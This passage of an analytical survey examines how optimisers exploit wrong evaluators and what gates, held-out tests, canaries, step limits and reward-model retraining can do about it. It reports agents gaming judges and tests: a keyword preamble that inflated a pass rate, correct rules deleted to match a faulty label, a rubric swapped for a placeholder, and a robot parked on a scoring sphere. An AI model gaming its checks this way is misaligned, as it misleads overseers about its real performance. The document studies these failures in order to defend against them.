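Limiting updates and correcting the evaluator both leave some error in the score, and the system still uses that score to choose which changes to keep. The third view is that no score from an evaluator in the loop should be final, because an optimiser tends to find the evaluator's errors. Outside checks, which the system doesn't train on, should be able to block a change however much its score improved. Selection on real outcomes plays a similar role in Lo and Zhao's population of agents.

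In the one-number model, a check that measured the true loss would halt the run at step 11. But a check can also be wrong. Suppose a check rejects any update that moves x further from the check's estimate of the optimum. The table shows the results for several estimates, with the evaluator's target still at 5.

| Check's optimum | Accepted updates | Final x | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 4 | −4.84 | 11.72 |
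| 0 | 10 | −0.23 | 0.03 |
| 2.5 | 17 | 2.50 | 3.12 |
| 5 | All | 5.00 | 12.50 |

A check that shares the evaluator's whole error never blocks anything. One that shares half the error has about the same effect as correcting half of the evaluator's error. A check that is wrong in the opposite direction blocks useful updates and is hardly better than no check. To be useful, a check therefore needs both veto power and reasonably small errors that differ from the evaluator's.

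### Wahi's prompt-rewriting loops

The most detailed case for this view is Vansh Wahi's field report, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*. Over several months in 2026, Wahi ran loops in which language models rewrote prompts to raise their scores. The work covered about fifty iterations and ten evaluation suites of 9 to 100 cases each. Nine suites dealt with contracts and legal compliance, and the tenth with software quality.

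In one failure, a program that converted human reviewers' feedback into labels marked a clause compliant whenever it did not find a particular piece of text. It gave this label to an agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses. When a model correctly flagged the omission, the evaluator counted a false alarm. To fix this supposed error, the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt, which raised the score but made the system worse at its task.

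The wording change that raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, with no gain in precision, did not depend on a faulty label. The judge compared the system's explanations with reference explanations and gave too much weight to certain keywords. The optimiser found this weakness by itself and made the system begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of those keywords.

In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced a judge's scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge's answers no longer had the expected format, so the surrounding software gave every item a default score of 3 out of 5. The human scores were closer to 3 than to the original judge's scores, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the loop adopted the placeholder.

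These incidents show that optimisers find such errors in working systems, but not how often, because Wahi recorded failures as they came up and did not search for them systematically.

### Six rounds of judge correction

Wahi also tried to correct an evaluator. A judge model rated 54 software repositories from 1 to 5, and Wahi measured how often its ratings exactly matched the reference scores.

| Round | Change to the judge | Exact matches | Agreement | Average error |
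|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (original rubric) | 25 | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions to counter leniency | 24 | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks in server code | 25 | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Extra verification steps | 24 | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for a similar fault in interface code | 23 | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before score | 28 | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Four rounds of rubric changes brought no lasting gain. In round 6, Wahi left the rubric unchanged and made the judge write its rationale before its score. According to Wahi, a model that gives the score first commits to a number and then produces reasons for it. A model also has to follow a fixed order of output, even if it disregards advice in the rubric.

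This design rule is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. Round 6 matched only three more repositories than the original rubric, and each figure comes from a single run. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 repositories. The other 39 reference labels came from a model tuned to score within 0.3 points of the engineers on average, so the table mostly measures agreement with another model.

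The round 6 prompt's scores matched the engineers' on 80 percent of the 15 repositories the engineers scored, which implies a match on about 41 percent of the other 39. Overfitting probably explains part of the gap, because Wahi had tuned the judge on those 15, and errors in the model-made labels could explain some of it too. Putting the rationale first is itself a correction of the evaluator, so the table is weak evidence against correction in general.

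### Separating proposing from approving

In the system that Wahi built in response, no component can both propose a change and apply it. One language model diagnoses failures, a second drafts a change to the prompt, and a third, called the Teacher, reviews the draft. None of them can run tests or edit the prompt. A coordinating agent does both, but it can apply a change only after two kinds of approval, and it keeps the change only after a test:

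1. Mechanical checks: the change may add at most one example and normally make at most two edits. It must not tell the model to read files or run commands, and the prompt must still work with the surrounding software.
2. Review: the Teacher judges whether the new text states a general rule or merely memorises particular cases.
3. Retesting: the pass rate on the training cases must not fall.

The Teacher's approval cannot override a failed mechanical check. These checks also use almost no compute. In one run with 100 cases, the three models used about 15,000 tokens (short pieces of text) to diagnose, draft and review, while the tests used about 45 million.

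The caps on edits restrict change less than they appear to. Wahi notes in the later comparison of defences that one edit can replace a large block of text, and that a cap on each iteration doesn't limit the total change over many iterations.

A more serious weakness is that the retest uses the same score that the loop is meant to raise. Deleting the tax rules would have passed the retest because it improved agreement with the faulty label. A short deletion could also pass every mechanical check, leaving only the Teacher, another language model, to reject it.

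*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) applies a similar separation to a research agent that can rewrite its own prompts and tools. The agent can't edit the grading programs, the private test data or the budget. It can adopt a change to itself only if its scores on both visible and held-out tasks fall by no more than 0.03 and its costs rise by no more than half. If a score rises by more than 0.3, a person reviews the change, because a gain that large may not be real.

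Such precautions seem necessary because agents exploited lenient scorers four times in Ganesan's experiments, usually within a single iteration. But the experiments barely tested the gate on self-modification. The agent tried to adopt only one set of instructions it had written for itself, and the gate rejected those instructions because of their cost.

A system can still improve under a fixed gate. In *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026), the system can't edit its own acceptance criteria or use old test cases alone to justify adopting a change. Under these rules, a small model's accuracy on held-out cases still rose from 20 to 70 percent.

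### Held-out cases

Held-out cases are test cases that the system doesn't train on. Wahi sets them aside once, at the start of a run. The models that propose and review changes never see them, and the coordinating agent reads only their overall pass rate. If the pass rate rises on the training cases but not on the held-out ones, the agent records a warning. The loop in *Regimes* (2026) is stricter because it automatically discards a change that helps on the training cases but fails on the held-out ones.

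Such a test needs enough cases. In Wahi's largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this the only result in the report that supports a claim of generalisation, but a 10.5-point rise on 19 cases is a net gain of only two cases. Seven of the ten suites had fewer than 20 cases and therefore no held-out set. Most of the other held-out sets had four to eight cases.

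Suppose a change breaks one case in ten and improves none. Eight randomly chosen held-out cases would include none of the broken ones 43 percent of the time. To reduce that risk below 5 percent, the designer would need 29 cases.

Held-out cases also become less reliable as they are reused. If a useless change has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 50 such changes passes is 92 percent. Moser and colleagues point out that a system can learn to predict a hidden gate's decisions from its past verdicts alone. Wahi recommends keeping a final set of cases that is never used to decide which changes to accept.

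Even unlimited new cases would not fix a biased judge. New cases can reveal that a system has memorised old ones, but a trick that fools the judge on every case will also raise the held-out score. The keyword preamble could easily have passed such a test. If the same faulty program labels both the training and held-out cases, both sets can reward deleting correct rules.

Tests that run code can have shared blind spots too. *SWE-Proof* (2026) audited software fixes that had passed every test in SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of real programming problems. The audit looked for inputs on which each fix behaved differently from the reference solution, and it overturned the passing verdict for 26.8 percent of the fixes.

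### Cases that no honest system can pass

Wahi's most original check began as an accident. The reference answer for one contract case required the system to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation, which no sensible analysis would do. This case exposed a leak in some early runs, where agents had access to the answers and scored 100 percent on six suites. Without the answers, they scored between 35.3 and 88.9 percent on those suites.

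Wahi now adds such cases deliberately and calls them canaries. If a system passes one, that triggers an audit before anyone relies on the score. The designer doesn't need to know how a system might obtain the answers, because the check tests only for the impossible result.

A canary still detects only a narrow range of failures. The keyword preamble raised a pass rate to 80 percent without leaked answers, so no perfect score aroused suspicion. A system could also evade a canary by using leaked answers selectively. Wahi adds that passing a canary is a warning, not proof of cheating, since coincidence or a software bug could cause it. Canaries should stay out of the main quality score, which would otherwise reward the loop for passing them.

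*ImpossibleBench* (2025) applies the same idea systematically to programming. It takes tasks from existing benchmarks and changes the tests so that they contradict the written specification. For example, a test that correctly expects an answer of 4 might now expect 5. Following the specification means failing the changed tests, so a model's pass rate indicates how often it exploits them.

### How much the 13 interventions prove

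Wahi counts 13 occasions on which the automatic checks rejected or reversed a change.

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
| The change told the model to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The change added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 |
| The system passed an impossible case | 1 |

The Teacher had approved all six changes that lowered the pass rate. One of them reduced a suite's score from 88.9 to 33.3 percent. This is good evidence that changes need to be tested, not just read. But the ordinary score revealed these regressions, so they don't show that the checks protect against a wrong score.

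Both rejections for too many examples seem to come from mismatched rules, because the optimiser's instructions allowed three examples and the check allowed one. The count also includes the placeholder incident, although Wahi writes elsewhere that the loop adopted the placeholder and only a human audit caught it. The strongest evidence for the checks is therefore the three blocked instructions and the impossible case. There was no comparison run without the checks, so it is unclear how much harm they prevented.

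The Teacher could become another target for optimisation. After a rejection, the optimiser gets up to three attempts and retains the Teacher's objections. Wahi acknowledges that a change accepted on the third attempt may be better, or may only satisfy the Teacher better. All the evidence comes from one author's systems and one family of models, and outsiders can't inspect the software.

### Judging the text or measuring the result

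*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) reports a controlled comparison of gates that accept or reject an AI agent's changes. The agent edited a website over six rounds to attract more sign-ups from visitors simulated by a program it could not access. Only the gate varied, and each gate had three runs. The original website averaged 33.3 sign-ups.

| Gate | Accepted changes (of 6) | Share that did not help | Best sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
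|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own verdict | 6.0 | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger judge model | 3.0 | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measured sign-ups | 2.7 | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent described every change as an improvement, so its own verdict was useless as a gate. The zero in the last row follows from the design, because that gate accepts only changes that raise sign-ups. The judge read the complete files, which showed what had changed but not how visitors would respond. Although it was told to be critical, 44 percent of the changes it accepted made things worse, and it rejected 38 percent of the real improvements.

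In a second task, where success depended on five written requirements that anyone could check in the files, the same judge accepted no useless changes. A judge that reads text may therefore be enough when the text contains the evidence of success. The exact percentages matter less than this contrast between the tasks, because there were only three runs per gate and the visitors were simulated.

The gate also doesn't need to give the agent much information. In Park and Choi's small experiment, telling the agent only whether each change had passed, and not the number of sign-ups, lowered the final average slightly, from 113.0 to 110.0. Withholding the details makes the gate harder for the agent to study.

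But the outcome gate had a flaw too, because a real outcome can be hard to fake and still leave out something the designers care about. When the agent removed the step that verified visitors' email addresses, sign-ups rose and the gate accepted the change. The judge had rejected a similar change because it would add unverified accounts.

### Passing every check and still failing

*What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes a loop with more elaborate tests. Over 123 rounds, AI agents rewrote a simulated robot's software to try to get the robot to put condiments on the top shelf of a fridge. The tests replayed recorded failures, then compared the old and new software in fresh scenes and on a held-out task. Changes kept passing these tests, but the robot never completed the fridge task.

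Some of the tests were too coarse. One required a change to fix 60 percent of the recorded failures of a given kind, but usually only one or two had been recorded, and fixing one of two was not enough. Other tests were too lenient. They required no improvement when the old software already did perfectly in fresh scenes, and about two dozen changes passed by fixing failures that the agents had already seen. The tests were also noisy. When Wang repeated comparisons in which the old and new software had differed, nearly half of the differences disappeared.

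The task took about fifteen steps, and the robot usually failed at an early one. Even a real improvement to the software for later steps might make no difference to the result, because the robot seldom used it.

People had to make 113 repairs to the tests, memory and instructions, about two for every change the loop accepted. For example, the evaluator had judged whether an object was within reach by drawing a sphere around the base of the robot's arm, and the agents learned to park the robot exactly on the sphere's surface, where it could not grasp the object. Evaluator correction is therefore still necessary with outside checks, because someone has to correct the checks.

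Automating that work creates the same problem. In one of Ganesan's runs, an agent wrote the scoring program, a second agent tried to break it, and a third checked the final result without seeing the program. The score pointed in the wrong direction, and none of the checks caught it.

Moser and colleagues prove that no automated gate can judge every program correctly. Suppose a gate always reaches a verdict on whether a proposed program is better than the current one. Someone can then construct a program that runs the gate on itself, fails at its task if the gate accepts it, and succeeds if the gate rejects it, so either verdict is wrong. Hiding the gate makes such a program harder to construct but doesn't make the gate correct.

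This is a worst-case result, so useful gates can still exist for ordinary programs. A time limit on every test restores the guarantee, but only for performance within that limit, so Moser and colleagues also recommend occasional tests with a longer time limit. The theorem doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person, though that person may still be wrong.

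## Whether small steps prevent large drift

A gate evaluates changes one at a time, and a step limit restricts the size of each one. The limit applies to the distance from the previous version, not from the starting version, so small changes in the same direction can add up to a large drift. In the one-number model, a step limit delays the system's arrival at 5 but doesn't prevent it. Step limits do protect well against errors that are large but rare.

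### What trust regions and clipping limit

Engineers limit steps mostly to keep the system's estimates reliable, which has little to do with wrong evaluators. In reinforcement learning, a system collects data with its current policy and uses the data to estimate which changes would raise its reward. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) explains that this estimate is reliable only for policies close to the one that collected the data. A trust region is the neighbourhood in which the algorithm relies on the estimate.

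Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a method from 2015, caps the average KL divergence between the old and new policies at each update. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced this cap with a rule that is easier to compute. Their method, PPO, later became a common way to train language models. Let r be an action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Let A, the advantage, be an estimate of how much better the action did than expected. For each action, PPO's objective is the smaller of these two quantities:

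rA and clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A

The clip function replaces r with the nearest number between 0.8 and 1.2. If an action did better than expected, making it more than 20 percent more likely doesn't improve the objective any further. The same is true of making an action that did worse than expected more than 20 percent less likely. Changes in the wrong direction still count in full, so reversing them improves the objective.

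Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping averaged 0.82, the best KL penalty 0.74, and training without a limit −0.39. These results are a strong reason to limit steps. However, the experiments judged each policy by the reward it had trained on, so they tested stability but not protection against a wrong reward.

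After each round of updates, the new policy becomes the old one, and the next 20 percent change is measured from it. Suppose an exploit starts with a probability of one in a million. If every round makes it 20 percent likelier, it becomes almost certain after 76 rounds. Many training runs last much longer than 76 updates. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) mentions one in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

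Even if each update's KL divergence is capped, the total divergence can grow faster than the sum of the individual divergences. In an example from Schulman and colleagues, one round of updates moved a policy by a divergence of about 0.02. If a policy draws its actions from a normal distribution of fixed width, the divergence grows with the square of the distance moved. Fifty rounds of that size would take such a policy to a divergence of about 50 from its starting point if they all went in the same direction, and typically to about 1 if their directions were random.

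Designers of these methods want to limit updates without changing the final solution. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) adds a trust region to a method for training robot policies and notes that the trust region does not bias the final solution of the policy-improvement step. This is an advantage if the evaluator is right, but it also means that the limit does not correct the solution if the evaluator is wrong.

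### The one-number model with a cap

Suppose the one-number system can move by at most 0.2 per step. The evaluator's target is still 5, and each step still closes a tenth of the remaining gap, up to that limit.

| Step | Capped x | True loss with cap | True loss without cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| 10 | −8.00 | 32.00 | 0.03 |
| 20 | −6.00 | 18.00 | 5.04 |
| 30 | −4.00 | 8.00 | 9.52 |
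| 50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 12.12 |
| 65 | 3.00 | 4.50 | 12.42 |
| 100 | 4.95 | 12.25 | 12.50 |
| Limit | 5.00 | 12.50 | 12.50 |

The capped system reaches the true optimum at step 50, whereas the uncapped system passes it between steps 10 and 11. Whether the cap appears to help therefore depends on when both systems are stopped. At step 10, the true loss is 32 with the cap and 0.03 without it. At step 50, it is 0 with the cap and 12.1 without it. The cap is a disadvantage for the first 28 steps and an advantage after that, but the advantage disappears as both systems settle at 5.

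The cap can't change the resting point because it has no effect there. Without a cap, the first step would be 1.5, and later steps would shrink as x approached 5. From x = 3 onward, the uncapped step is 0.2 or less, so the cap no longer restricts it. The same is true of any system that slows down as it approaches a fixed wrong target.

The cap keeps the system near the true optimum for longer. The capped system stays within 1 unit of the optimum for 11 consecutive steps, from 45 to 55, while the uncapped system does so for only four, from 9 to 12. Someone who occasionally measures true performance is therefore much more likely to catch the capped system at a good point. If nobody measures true performance, the extra time has no lasting benefit.

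### Caps that add up to a finite total

Step caps alone guarantee bounded total movement if their sum is finite. If the first cap is 1 and each later cap is 0.9 times the one before, the caps add up to 10. The system that starts at −10 then approaches but never passes the true optimum at 0, even though the step indicated by the evaluator is always 0.5 larger than the cap.

This works perfectly only because the total happens to equal the distance from the start to the true optimum. If the system started at −20, the same caps would leave it at −10 forever, with a true loss of 50, even if the evaluator were correct. A finite total is another form of distance limit. It restricts useful learning as much as harmful drift, and choosing it is as difficult as choosing the strength of a fixed anchor.

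Shrinking the caps toward zero is not enough to prevent large drift. The caps 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on approach zero, but their sum grows without limit. With these caps, the system passes the true optimum after about 12,000 steps and still approaches 5, though extremely slowly.

Every real run ends, so a constant cap on each step also limits the total distance a system can move. That limit is often too large to be useful. A thousand steps of 0.2 allow 200 units of movement, and the one-number system starts only 15 units from the wrong target.

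### Rare large errors and constant small ones

So far, the evaluator has made the same error at every step. Suppose instead that its target is the correct value, 0, in 95 percent of steps and 100 in the other 5 percent. The average target is still 5, so the uncapped system still settles around 5, but it swings widely because each wrong target moves it a tenth of the way to 100. Its average true loss is 25.

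With a cap of 0.2, the system rests at about 0.1, and its average true loss is only 0.01. Each false reading now raises x by just 0.2, and each correct reading lowers it by a tenth of its value. The two effects balance when

0.95 × 0.1x = 0.05 × 0.2

which gives x ≈ 0.105. The cap has removed almost all of the systematic error without anyone having to identify the false readings.

Limiting each update makes the size of an evaluator's error nearly irrelevant. A target of 100 moves the system no further in one step than a target 2 units away. The result then depends mainly on how often the evaluator is wrong in each direction. The table compares four evaluators, with the true optimum at 0.

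| Evaluator's target | Average target | Resting point without cap | Resting point with cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 in 25% of steps, otherwise 0 | 5 | 5 | 0.7 |
| 100 in 5% of steps, otherwise 0 | 5 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 100 in 60% of steps, otherwise 0 | 60 | 60 | 99 |

The first three evaluators have the same average error, but the cap helps only when the error is concentrated in a minority of steps. In the last row, most readings are wrong, and the cap makes the outcome much worse because it makes the system follow the majority of readings.

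Rare extreme readings can also be correct. Suppose 5 percent of the cases a system handles call for 100 and the rest call for 0. The strategy with the lowest average squared error is then 5. The uncapped system averages 5, while the capped system rests at about 0.1 and barely responds to the unusual cases. The cap now introduces a systematic error of about 4.9 instead of removing one. A designer who adds a cap to remove systematic error is therefore assuming that the extreme readings are mistakes.

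### Small errors that pass robust filters

Research on distributed training has tested how large and small errors differ in practice. Engineers often train a large model on many computers, called workers. Each worker computes a gradient from its own share of the data, and a central server averages the gradients into one update. The literature calls faulty or malicious workers Byzantine. The server can guard against them by replacing the average with a robust rule, such as the median of the workers' values for each parameter. A few extreme values then have little influence, just as a reading of 100 has little influence on the capped system.

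Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) showed in *A Little Is Enough* that small, consistent changes from 20 percent of the workers went undetected by all existing defences and degraded an image classifier's accuracy by 50 percent.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove that better filters of the same kind would not solve the problem. They consider every rule that ignores which worker sent which gradient in earlier rounds. For any such rule, there is a problem on which the excess loss stays at or above a level proportional to

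δσ²/μ

Here δ is the fraction of bad workers, σ² is the variance of the honest workers' gradients, and μ again measures the steepness of the loss. Further rounds of training don't lower this floor. The variance appears in the formula because, in a single round, a slightly shifted gradient looks like an honest worker's noisy one.

In the proposed remedy, each worker sends a running average of its recent gradients, which cancels most of the honest workers' noise but preserves any consistent error. For example, a constant error of 5 is hard to see in one reading if the noise has a standard deviation of 5. In an average of 100 readings, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.5, a tenth of the error. The server then limits how far each worker's average can pull the result away from the previous round's result.

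Karimireddy and colleagues tested this on image recognition with 25 workers, five of them malicious. With both the averaging and the limit, accuracy nearly matched that of training without an attack. With the limit alone, accuracy fell substantially, as it did with the other robust rules. In this experiment, limiting each worker's influence protected against accumulating errors only when the server could also compare the workers over time.

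The remedy depends on conditions that most training runs with a wrong evaluator do not meet. Most of the workers must be honest, so that the bad ones stand out, and the bad workers must be the same ones in every round. If they can change between rounds, the floor applies to all algorithms, including those with memory. A run with one reward model has no honest majority to compare it with. Several reward models could help, but only if most of them don't share the error.

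Like a cap, a robust rule can reject correct information when it is rare. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model to recognise handwritten digits, using data in which half the examples came from one class, a quarter from the next, and so on. Although there were no bad workers, several median-like rules treated the gradients from uncommon digits as outliers. The model learned only the two most common classes, which made up 75 percent of the data, so its accuracy stopped at 75 percent.

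### How far real systems move under a step limit

Few experiments separately measure how much a policy changes with each update and how much it changes in total. *Simple Flow Gradient* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports both for policies controlling simulated robot arms. The policies first learned to imitate human demonstrations, then improved by trial and error using a critic, a network that predicts how well an action will turn out.

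They defined the size of an update as the change it caused in the robot's actions over a fixed set of situations. At the end of each episode, they scaled back any update larger than the limit, so no update could exceed it by more than a small numerical tolerance. They compared this limit with an anchor that pulled the policy toward the demonstrated actions. In a tool-hanging task, the approximate distances were as follows.

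| Method | Total path length | Net distance from start |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1,400 | 3.3 |
| Step limit | 80 | 2.3 |
| Anchor | 430 | 1.1 |

The step limit shortened the path by 94 percent but reduced the net distance by only 30 percent, so most of the movement it removed must have been back and forth and would have cancelled out anyway. The path was more than five times as long with the anchor as with the step limit, but the anchor still kept the policy closer to where it started.

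A longer experiment on kitchen tasks, with a tighter step limit, shows the same difference over time. Although the limit restricted every update, the policy's distance from its starting point grew from 0.60 after 300,000 training steps to 1.78 at the end of the run. When Tang and colleagues added an anchor, the distance was 0.36 after 300,000 steps and 0.38 at the end.

The additional movement was useful in this case. By the end, the policy with only a step limit completed the whole kitchen sequence 99 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for the anchored policy. The reward was actual task success, so moving toward higher reward was mostly learning and not harmful drift. These distances show what each limit restricts, but not which limit is safer when the reward is wrong.

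With the step limit, the tool-hanging policy's average success never fell below its starting level. Without it, the policy quickly lost the skill it had learned from people and did not succeed again until about 400,000 steps into the run. Both versions ended at about 90 percent success. As in the one-number model, the limit had much more effect along the way than on the final result.

PPO's clipping is a looser limit than the one in this experiment. According to *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024), clipping is meant to remove the incentive to push the new policy away from the old one. The policy can still move away, because all the actions share the same network and an update meant for one action also changes the others. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) finds that PPO neither strictly bounds the probability ratio nor enforces a well-defined trust region. *Implementation Matters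 in Deep Policy Gradients* reports that TRPO enforces its trust region precisely, whereas PPO's depends heavily on how engineers carry out the optimisation.

In language models, the actions are tokens, and the limit applies to each one separately, so small changes to each token's probability can multiply into a huge change in the probability of a particular answer. If every token in a 100-token answer became 20 percent more likely, the whole answer would become about 80 million times as likely.

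Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026), in *Or Else*, measured how much token probabilities changed in a language model with one billion parameters, and tested a smoother rule in place of PPO's clipping. With standard PPO, which nominally limits the change to 20 percent, a token's probability typically differed by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.6 from its value under the version of the model that wrote the training answers. With GRPO, a related method that scores each answer relative to others for the same question, the typical factor was at least 150 for most of the run. The smoother rule did not consistently reduce either figure.

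Rane and colleagues conclude that cumulative policy drift is the main problem their study leaves unsolved. However, their measurements restart with each new batch of answers, so they show large movement within single rounds, not total distance from the original model. The experiment was also small, with three runs per method and two answers per question for GRPO. GRPO might do better with larger groups of answers. Still, the results show that a clipping setting of 0.2 does not limit policy change to 20 percent per round.

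### Accepted improvements that add up to a loss

A developer could respond by requiring each update to pass a strict test as well as stay within a size limit. Moser and colleagues prove that this can fail even if the test measures its score without error. Their proof extends their chain of programs under a time limit to 2k tasks, where each update speeds up one task and ruins another.

The gate in this construction accepts an update exactly when the update raises the measured score. Every update in the chain does, so the gate accepts them all. After k updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to k, while the true score has fallen from 2k to k.

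Small steps do not prevent large drift here. Each update changes the outcome of only two tasks. With 1,000 tasks, that is 0.2 percent of the total, so a cap of 1 percent per update would not block any of the updates. After 500 updates, the program has lost half of its abilities. Even if every update is guaranteed to improve the measured score, the true score can still fall.

Moser and colleagues recommend occasional longer tests, which make the loss visible because the slow correct answers count again. The longer time limit must exceed the time the slow answers take, and for any fixed limit, someone could construct a similar chain with even slower programs. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast drift can grow if the system adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

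Step limits are much more useful when the developer regularly runs long tests, because the limits restrict how much can go wrong between tests. If each update can ruin at most one task and a long test follows every 50 updates, the updates can ruin at most 50 tasks before the developer has a chance to notice.

The one-number model shows how a cap on step size works together with periodic measurement of the true loss. Suppose someone measures the true loss every ten steps and keeps the best version found. With a cap of 0.2, one measurement always falls within 1 unit of the true optimum, so the best version has a true loss of at most 0.5. Without the cap, unlucky timing can leave the best version with a true loss of about 2.5. The capped system is slower, though, needing about 50 steps to reach the region that the uncapped system reaches in ten.

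## Whether a system recovers once its evaluator is corrected

At step 30, the one-number system has drifted to x = 4.36. If the designers then correct the evaluator's target from 5 to 0, the same update rule that caused the drift reverses it. Each step removes a tenth of x, so x is below 0.5 after 21 steps. Correcting the target later would make little difference, since a system that had fully settled at 5 would need 22 steps.

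The designers could instead reset the system to an earlier version and retrain it. Retraining from the original start at −10 would take 29 steps to come within 0.5 of the optimum, so continuing from the current version is faster. A copy saved at step 10 is already that close, but the designers could identify it only if they had measured the true loss.

Recovery is easy here because only x depends on the past. The system keeps no old data, its step size never shrinks, and no other system has learned from its outputs. Language models usually differ on all of these points.

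### Retraining a reward model on new answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy on a reward model of human preferences. In iterated RLHF, people compare new answers from the latest policy, and a new reward model learns from the comparisons before the policy trains again. This corrects the evaluator for the kind of answers the policy now gives.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran this procedure for four rounds with a policy of 410 million parameters and reward models of 70 or 160 million. As in the experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, a larger reward model, here with 7 billion parameters, replaced human judges. In each round it compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the policy then trained for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. Wolf and colleagues used eight random seeds for every configuration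 except one, which had four.

After one round, the policies that had moved furthest collapsed, and the judge's average score was negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that started each round from the original model could move just as far and still score above zero.

The size of the improvement depended on the training data. Training each reward model on only the latest 1,000 comparisons helped a lot, so fresh comparisons are valuable even without increasing their number. Drawing 1,000 evenly from all rounds worked slightly better. Pooling every comparison was clearly best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round the pool was four times as large as the other datasets, which probably explains most of its advantage. By the second round it had reached the minimum of about 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues' reward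 models needed.

Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the old reward models instead of the old data. With 70 million parameters, averaging the models' scores or their parameters worked no better than using the latest model alone. With 160 million, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score worked nearly as well as pooling the data by the fourth round.

Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every configuration. In every round, the reward model's scores diverged from the judge's again once the policy had moved far enough, so each correction was reliable only near the answers it covered.

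### Old comparisons as a help and a hindrance

A reward model benefits from comparing answers that the policy no longer gives. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes a cycle that could explain why. The policy moves toward answers that the reward model overrates. New data correct those scores, but by then the policy has moved on to other overrated answers. If the reward model loses its earlier corrections, this cycle can continue indefinitely.

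Their simulation supports this explanation. The strategy consisted of ten numbers with a known optimum, and a small neural network served as the reward model. In each of 4,000 rounds, the network received five new samples with correct values. When it trained on only the latest 50 samples, the system approached the optimum and then drifted away. Keeping the latest 500 did not reliably prevent the drift, but keeping every sample brought the system close to the optimum. A larger network mostly prevented the drift even with only 50 samples.

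Gauthier and colleagues also propose changing the policy's training. Their method lowers the credit for an answer if retraining has just reduced its score. They tested it on a one-billion-parameter language model with 817 questions. A second model judged the new method's answer better 242 times and the standard method's better 201 times, with 374 ties. A version with access to the true preferences won 63 percent of the decided comparisons, but a designer with that access would have little need for a reward model.

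The labels were correct by definition in both sets of experiments. If the early labels have a systematic error, pooling them with later ones preserves it. Suppose the target in the one-number model is the average of all labels so far, and the first 30 labels are 5. After the correction, every new label is 0, but the target takes 30 steps to fall to 2.5. The system needs about 280 steps after the correction to get below 0.5, compared with 21 if the designers discard the old labels. Someone who discovers a bias in past judgments should therefore relabel or remove them before adding new ones.

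### Continuing a damaged policy or starting again

Wolf and colleagues compared starting each new round of policy training from the original model, from the latest policy, and from a blend of the latest policy's parameters and those it had at the start of the previous round.

Restarting from the original model was the most robust approach. The continued policies overoptimised in the first two rounds, and their average score from the judge stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Restarted policies whose reward models used the same sampling method improved in every round. Blending brought steady gains on average and did better with the larger reward model, but the runs that had overoptimised most severely did not recover.

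Wolf and colleagues link the failure to falling entropy, a measure of how varied a policy's answers are. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only the answers a policy produces. Suppose overoptimisation has reduced the probability of a good kind of answer to one in 10,000. A batch of 256 answers then contains one only about 2.5 percent of the time, and in the rest even a perfect reward model has no answer of that kind to reward. Losing variety therefore slows recovery, much as a smaller step size would. If the one-number system closed a hundredth of its gap at each step instead of a tenth, its recovery from 4.36 would take 216 steps.

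However, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of lost variety from other causes. By the end of the fourth round, a continued policy had trained for 24,000 steps and a restarted one for 6,000. A continued policy also generated the answers used to train the next reward model, so a damaged policy may have led to a worse evaluator. Its KL penalty was measured from the start of the current round, so it did not limit total distance from the original policy.

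The models were tiny by current standards, and a larger policy might retain more variety. The simulated judge had no human biases. The results are good evidence that a better evaluator may fail to repair a damaged policy, but much weaker evidence about how quickly developers could correct a human bias.

Training a new policy from scratch removes the damage to the policy, but the evaluator may still contain errors. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a learned correction to a faulty reward. New policies trained on the repaired reward performed almost optimally in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose simulation, though, performance got worse when training continued much longer than it had during the repair. The paper therefore recommends training a new policy for only as many steps as the repair used.

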